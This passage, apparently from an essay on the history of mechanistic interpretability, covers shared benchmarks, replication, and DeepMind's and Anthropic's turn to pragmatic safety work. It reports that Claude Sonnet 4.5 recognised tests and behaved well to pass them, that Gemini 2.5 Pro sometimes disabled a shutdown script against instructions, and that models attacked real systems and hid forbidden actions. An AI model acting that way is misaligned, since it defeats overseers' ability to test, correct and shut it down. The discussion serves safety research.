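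Exact patching did not always score better than attribution patching, which approximates it. On the Mary-and-John task, exact patching came within 0.02 of perfect on GPT-2 Small, but on a small Qwen model its CMD was 0.49, while the approximation with integrated gradients got 0.02. Mueller and colleagues think this may be because exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. They also note that exact patching tests each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when many change together. Vig and colleagues had encountered that problem with neurons in 2020.

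The other track uses interchange interventions to test whether a method has found a particular variable, such as the carried digit in addition. A model that adds 17 + 25 the way children learn at school computes 7 + 5 = 12 and carries a 1. In 30 + 47, the carried digit is 0. If a researcher has correctly located the carried digit in the model, replacing its value in the first sum with its value from the second should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

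Distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger's group, did best here. It trains directions in the activations until the swaps work. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons, the same disappointing result that AxBench and Google DeepMind had reported using different methods.

### The shared task at BlackboxNLP

BlackboxNLP turned the benchmark into a competition for its 2025 edition. BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025) announced it on 14 May, with results due on 1 August, and told entrants to join a Discord server. Shared tasks, in which teams apply their own methods to the same data, are a long-established practice in NLP. The NLP community was now offering this practice to mechanistic interpretability researchers, who had mostly compared their methods ad hoc.

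Four teams, all academic, entered ten methods. Arad and colleagues call the number of submissions relatively small. The teams also weren't very independent of each other or of the organisers. Eight of the nine people on the team that entered the variable track also belonged to one of the circuit teams, and another circuit team included Belinkov and Dana Arad, who were organising the task.

The circuit teams tried three ideas. Philipp Mondorf and colleagues averaged the importance scores from several existing methods. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues noticed that some connections seemed to help on one sample of the data and hurt on another, so they filtered those out and chose among the rest more carefully. Nicolò Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output instead of single connections. On the Mary-and-John task they got these results:

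| Method | GPT-2 Small, CMD | Qwen, CMD | GPT-2 Small, CPR | Qwen, CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients (baseline) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Combined scores (Mondorf) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Better selection of connections (Nikankin) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| Whole paths (Brunello) | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

Combining scores clearly raised CPR, but CMD had almost no room to improve because the baseline was already near zero. Arad and colleagues overstate the results when they write that all submissions matched or beat even the strongest baselines. The path method did well on GPT-2 Small but scored 0.57 on Qwen, not far from the 0.72 of a randomly chosen circuit. Nikankin's method did similarly poorly on multiple-choice questions with Llama. Many cells in the full results are empty, and nobody compared how much computing each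 method needed.

In the variable track, Lea Hirlimann and colleagues extended distributed alignment search by letting it bend the activation space as well as rotate it. One task asks for facts about cities, such as which continent Paris is on, and tests whether a method can change one fact at a time. With Llama, the percentages of successful swaps, averaged over layers, were:

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
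|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 68 | 53 | 58 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 64 | 50 | 55 |
| Distributed alignment search | 75 | 58 | 63 |
| Simple bend (Hirlimann) | 84 | 70 | 72 |
| More flexible bend (Hirlimann) | 83 | 70 | 72 |

These are large gains, though the simple bend did not improve results on the carried digit in addition (53%, against 54% for the baseline). Arad and colleagues were also wary of the gains, because a sufficiently flexible method can "find" a variable that the model does not contain by computing the variable itself. They compare this to the earlier problem of probes that memorise, and they ask for more controls before anyone concludes that the model uses what the new methods found. The people running the competition knew that history, and this time the warning came out with the results.

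### Checking published results

BlackboxNLP 2026 added a special track for papers of up to six pages that try to reproduce well-known interpretability findings. The organisers worried about popular methods that give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, and about findings that hold for only one model or dataset. They asked for random baselines, effect sizes and tests on new models. They acknowledged that reproductions are usually hard to publish.

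The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at NeurIPS had reached a similar position the year before. In their *Reminder* (2025) to authors, the organisers invited replications and critiques and said they would reject papers that downplayed important limitations. The two communities' standards of evidence had become hard to distinguish, at least in their calls for papers.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) aims to go beyond occasional replications. It describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour in a model, and a third that found both partly right but impossible to compare because they used different methods. Ordinary peer review did not prevent this conflict and offers nowhere to record how it was resolved. The paper proposes an online platform where people can post critiques, failed replications and partial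 results about a paper at any time. Experts would turn the practices that work into guidelines, and another system would track which arguments each claim depends on. Developers of medical AI, for instance, could then check whether a finding still held before relying on it.

The proposed platform would give published papers something like the comment section that Casper's post had on the forums, but better organised and longer-lasting. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* acknowledges that the platform depends on active users and has none yet. The paper appeared at the ACL's main conference in July 2026, which is notable because Fazl Barez, who co-wrote it, had helped organise the mechanistic workshops of 2024 and 2025.

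### Potts's advice

Anthropic and the interpretability start-up Goodfire invited academics and industry researchers to a meeting in late August 2025 titled "Interpretability: the next 5 years". They asked participants for short discussion papers. Christopher Potts, a linguist and NLP researcher at Stanford who had worked with Geiger on causal abstraction, posted a draft of his on 8 August.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) responded to arguments for dismissing the subject. He answered the claim that large networks are too complex to understand by arguing that people designed and built these systems, so the task should be easier than biology, which biologists haven't given up on. He answered the claim that interpretability never improves anything with a list of improvements. The list included H3, a language model design that members of the safety community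 had discussed in 2023 as a possible harm of publishing their research.

Potts had trouble answering one objection, that interpretability was not helping with safety. His example was OpenAI's GPT-4o becoming extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, traced its causes informally, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knew, none of this involved analysing circuits. Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would spend heavily on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and would also fund interpretability as a long-term investment for when such tests began to fail.

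He ended by recommending that the field develop deeper theory, analyse things people care about, make more concrete improvements to models, and "diversify away from AI safety". He hoped this would reduce scepticism and bring more of his colleagues into the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe had argued a year earlier that the safety community brought in the students and the money. These claims can both be true, since safety may attract some researchers and put off others. But the advice was easier to follow for NLP researchers, many of whom had never needed safety as a reason, than for people who had taken up the subject because of it.

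### Explainable AI

Links with explainable AI have mostly been through invitations. Been Kim gave a keynote at the mechanistic workshop at NeurIPS 2025, and Julius Adebayo helped organise it. Both were saliency sceptics who had worked on "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps", and Olah had chosen the field's name partly to impress such sceptics. Himabindu Lakkaraju, a Harvard researcher known for work on explainable AI, was on the senior programme committee of the New England meeting that year. In the other direction, Nanda was invited to speak at a 2024 NeurIPS workshop on interpretable AI. His talk, *Sparse Autoencoders* (Nanda, 2024), assessed how well the method had worked.

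Some organisers now describe the fields as one. IPAM's *Foundations of Interpretability* (2026) announces a week-long meeting at a mathematics institute in Los Angeles. It traces a single history from the expert systems of the 1980s, through models designed to be readable, to mechanistic interpretability. It describes the whole field as having learned from the sanity checks that untrained models can yield convincing explanations. The keywords for Dagstuhl's *Mechanistic Interpretation of Generative AI Models*, a seminar planned in Germany for October 2027, include "explainability".

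None of this provides a joint method or test like the benchmark that mechanistic and NLP researchers share. These programmes are for researchers and leave out the people explainable AI was meant to serve. A loan applicant who wants to know why the bank rejected the application, for example, has little use for a circuit.

### Who submits where, and whom they cite

By 2024 there were exceptions to the mechanistic community's neglect of NLP venues. Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Arthur Conmy published a study of attribution patching at that year's BlackboxNLP, and Conmy worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind. The paper by Lan and colleagues is another exception. BlackboxNLP's accepted papers for 2025 include a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, though the topic is weak evidence of which community the researchers came from.

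These are individual papers, and the larger pattern has changed less. The teams that entered BlackboxNLP's competition on mechanistic interpretability came from universities and partly from the organisers' own circle. The mechanistic workshop still meets at machine learning conferences, and its six organisers for 2026 no longer include Geva or Geiger (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026). Two of the six do have NLP connections. Andrew Lee presented at BlackboxNLP in 2023, and Iván Arcuschin is an author of the benchmark.

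Judging from the shared documents, citation habits have changed more than submission habits. Arad and colleagues cite *Zoom In* for the idea of a circuit, Vig and Geiger for interventions, and Belinkov's review for the pitfalls of probing. They also cite Nanda's blog post for attribution patching, although the ACL's rules would have allowed reviewers to excuse them for not knowing about it.

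## 2025 to 2026: Safety teams change course and the label widens

In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe thought the alignment community might one day lose interest in mechanistic interpretability. By December 2026, the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had made a more limited change. Both had stopped treating the full reverse engineering of networks as their main goal, but they still studied the inside of models, and other people still called this mechanistic interpretability.

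### Google DeepMind gives up on the whole network

Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's team, had already told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved from "ambitious" reverse engineering to "pragmatic" work on specific problems that people need to solve before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives.

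They thought interpretability had produced some useful safety tools, but that these all relied on a very incomplete understanding of the model. Near-complete understanding still seemed a long way off. They could not rule out that more time and investment would achieve it, and they did not want everyone else to stop trying.

They also regretted judging sparse autoencoders for much of 2024 by how accurately each one rebuilt a model's activations from a few directions. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be or what a researcher could do with a smaller one. The team learned much more by trying autoencoders on practical tasks, where simpler methods often did better.

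Their main example of the new approach came from Anthropic. Before its release, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests fell to 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8%. This was only a partial fix, but it didn't require reverse-engineering the network. Sparse autoencoders did no better than plain steering here.

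### Proxy tasks and simple methods

A project at DeepMind now typically starts from a "North Star", such as catching a model that is secretly scheming. Researchers can't test this on models that don't exist yet, so they choose a proxy task that gives a clear result on current models. For example, one group trains a hidden goal into a model, and a second group tries to discover it. Nanda and colleagues think a proxy task is good only if success would convince them that they were closer to the North Star.

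Nanda and colleagues also accept research that starts from curiosity, but only for a period fixed in advance. Their team tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising. At the end of the period, they want researchers to show that what they learned helps with some proxy task. They also advise caution with toy models and GPT-2 Small, which they consider too different from current models to trust without a special justification. By that standard, the Mary-and-John study and Nanda's own work on modular addition would have needed more justification.

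The team advises starting with the methods that take the least effort, such as prompting, probing and reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The team took this approach when Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to resist being shut down. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it was notified that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and comply. When the researchers told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

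Nobody looked inside the model in this experiment, so it isn't mechanistic interpretability even in the broad technical sense, and only the cultural senses could include it. Nanda and colleagues asked whether their approach was really "mech interp" and answered, "We would say no, it is not." They considered the question unimportant because they cared more about applying their skills to urgent problems than about what the team was called.

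### Anthropic's update

A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring models for misalignment that they don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

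Lindsey's first reason is that interpretability is increasingly needed. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did these things, and its outputs may not reveal this.

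This complicates DeepMind's advice to start with the written reasoning. The advice worked for Gemini because its confusion showed in that reasoning, but a model that reasons without writing out its steps could leave no such evidence. The two teams agree that safety problems should guide the research, but Lindsey's update makes a stronger case for looking at activations.

Neither team has withdrawn in the way Saphra and Wiegreffe had imagined. Anthropic, for example, has since trained Claude to translate its own activations into readable text, which is interpretability research even though it doesn't recover an algorithm from the weights. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists pragmatic interpretability as a separate research agenda, with an estimated 30 to 60 full-time staff. The agenda has loose boundaries, since the review lists the philosopher David Chalmers and Anthropic's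 chief executive, Dario Amodei, under it.

### An argument against the whole project

In April 2025, Amodei called for more work on mechanistic interpretability and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. The following month, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the field should get fewer resources. They compared AI models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracking every molecule. They also pointed out that an MRI scan shows activity in regions of the brain and can't trace a thought neuron by neuron.

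Their most interesting argument is that an explanation compressed enough for a person to keep in mind must leave out some of what a leading model does. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation might take up a kilobyte, about a billionth of the size. If the explanation captured everything the model does, it should be possible to build a far smaller model that does the same. What the explanation leaves out will often be the rare cases where safety problems occur.

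This is a good argument against expecting one person to understand a whole model at once, but it is less persuasive against a large collection of small explanations that a computer could store and search. The account of how GPT-2 Small picks "Mary" fits in a sentence and isn't meant to explain how the model handles French grammar. But even that account missed some of the backup heads, so the worry about rare cases applies to small explanations too.

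Hendrycks and Hiscott also reviewed the field's record, which includes serious failures of generalisation. In one study, a neuron in BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but it responded to quite different sentences in another dataset. In a second study, DeepMind researchers spent months finding components that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla used for one task, but the components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

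But the list also includes saliency maps, and Olah had coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work from those. Hendrycks and Hiscott then recommended representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop, as an alternative. No single technical sense of the label fits this argument, because the narrow sense excludes saliency maps and the broad sense includes representation engineering. They also wrote that DeepMind had deprioritized mechanistic interpretability that March. The team had deprioritized only sparse autoencoders, though its December announcement brought it closer to their description.

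One reader of the article doubted the division between bottom-up and top-down methods. The reader's group had fine-tuned a small Llama model on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius and examined 15 features that a sparse autoencoder had found. Removing them one at a time mostly had no effect, but some clusters of features that were active together had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature. The group started with a bottom-up tool but ended up studying patterns across many features, much as Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend.

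### The case for continuing

The case for full reverse engineering depends partly on a view of how science progresses. One commenter on DeepMind's announcement argued that open-ended curiosity drives many important discoveries, and that nobody can predict how a breakthrough will be used. Newton could hardly have explained how mechanics would change the world before he had worked it out. Someone else replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. Nanda and colleagues accepted that undirected research might produce the most important insights, and they wanted some of the field to continue with it. They thought the field already did too much of it because researchers enjoyed it, but Nanda and colleagues disagreed among themselves about the right amount.

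Much of this disagreement is about how soon AGI will arrive. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post defending the older aim, describes full understanding as a slow bet whose payoff nobody can specify in advance. The post concedes that people who expect powerful AI soon are hard to persuade, but still calls the pragmatic alternative "quietly broken". Someone who expects AGI in three years has more reason to prefer the pragmatic approach than someone who expects it in thirty and has time to wait for full understanding.

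A method can also succeed on a proxy task and fail at the real one. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that responds only to the explicit thought "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a test and still miss real deception. A researcher who understood the whole mechanism would know what the detector was responding to. DeepMind's answer is to keep looking for ways the proxy could fail, which is sensible but relies on the researchers thinking of the right ones.

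### "Ambitious" and "pragmatic"

These strategies have changed how people in the safety community use the label. The 2026 forum note that recorded the original meaning of the phrase also warns newcomers that the terms have since shifted:

| What the researcher does | Older name | Name by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineers a network's computation into parts that people can understand | Mech interp | Ambitious mech interp |
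| Uses weights or activations in any way to understand, explain or predict behaviour | Transparency techniques | Mech interp |

An old claim that "mech interp" would expose a deceptive model may therefore refer to reverse engineering, but a newcomer could easily think it refers to probes, which already exist and are much easier to build.

The note gives DeepMind's announcement as an example of the new, wider meaning, even though Nanda and colleagues had written that their approach was not mechanistic interpretability. Readers applied the label anyway, presumably because the work came from a well-known mechanistic interpretability team.

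In the comments, one reader asked whether people really used the phrase for linear probes, which have nothing to do with mechanisms, and thought that would be "perverse". Another answered that they did and linked to the posters from the 2026 mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML. In the workshop's description, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno define the subject as "the study of how neural networks function", which is broad enough to include probing studies. They also designed the programme around the debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches.

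The new terms don't correspond exactly to the older technical senses. "Mech interp" in the note is close to the broad technical sense. The ambitious kind has a stricter standard than the narrow technical sense, which includes partial explanations. Finding induction heads qualifies under the narrow sense, but it is only a small step towards understanding a whole model. "Pragmatic" refers to a researcher's aims and way of measuring progress, so it can include experiments that don't use a model's internals.

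Barez and colleagues treat pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six research orientations. Another is the study of how models develop during training. They write that previously scattered communities "increasingly converged under this term", and they count much research from before 2020 as part of the field's history. On this account, the linguist and the physicist with identical probing studies would both be doing mechanistic interpretability. The wider meaning makes it harder to exclude the linguist, but it also makes the label less informative about what either of them did.

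### Cammarata's neurons

In 2026, Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revived the argument about full understanding. Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, argued that he and others had misread the evidence as showing that neural networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly without first untangling them with sparse autoencoders.

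Part of Cammarata's evidence comes from re-examining his own earlier work. *Zoom In* introduced superposition with a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah had assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from this combination, but Cammarata now says that none do. He never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example. He also retrained InceptionV1 with an improved design but the same size and training data. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the retrained network.

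Cammarata thinks many neurons that seem to detect unrelated things started with one idea and spread to related ones. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron's training history suggests that the first and last are connected, though they would seem unrelated to someone who saw only those two.

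Cammarata then examined Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. Roughly 90% of these sides had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two results aren't directly comparable because the models and methods differ. He acknowledges that his percentages depend on what counts as "one thing" and whether one includes weak activations.

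These results challenge the assumption that superposition explains most of the confusing neurons in real models, though they don't refute the 2022 demonstration of superposition in toy networks.

The reaction was divided. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an *MIT Technology Review* report, one researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history and another the most important AI paper of the year. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks about buying or working with Goodfire.

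Christopher Potts objected that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Cammarata himself calls the essay "a working hypothesis". Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much.

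Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because someone can know what most of a model's neurons respond to and still have little idea how billions of connections turn those responses into an answer. Cammarata told *MIT Technology Review* that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Goodfire followed the essay with more measurements. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post by the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026), reports Goodfire's finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of language model increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. The post praises the work but notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results hold for those companies' unpublished designs.

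### Who was there first

Some of Cammarata's central ideas have precedents. Before *Zoom In* appeared, NLP researchers had identified individual neurons in translation models and used them to control translations. In a closer precedent, the non-profit research lab Transluce reported in November 2025 that circuits made of a language model's ordinary neurons could be about as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features. That result supports working with neurons directly, but it is separate from Cammarata's explanation of why some neurons seem to serve several functions. He traces that explanation to a "forgotten subsection" of a 2021 paper he had worked on.

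Both academics and safety researchers took part in this, so it would be hard to present it as another case of safety researchers overlooking academics. Zhengxuan Wu, who had led AxBench at Stanford, was a co-author of the Transluce study, as was Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor who has long worked on AI safety. The reported objections to Cammarata's essay also came from both groups. Potts is an NLP researcher, while Hilton and Nanda work on AI safety, and all three questioned how much the essay had established, not whether it was new.

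Nanda and colleagues wrote in their announcement that their ideas were not unique, and they thanked people who had made the same points earlier, including Potts, Stephen Casper and Been Kim. Nanda had been much less generous to academics in his 2022 reading list.

A commenter from within the safety community, evidently Dan Hendrycks, made the sharpest claim to have been right first. Replying to DeepMind's announcement, he thanked Nanda for changing course openly and linked to his own earlier criticisms of mechanistic interpretability. He called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed the community's "genius worship culture", naming Olah. Two years earlier, Yonatan Belinkov had complained that a paper Hendrycks co-wrote ignored earlier work.
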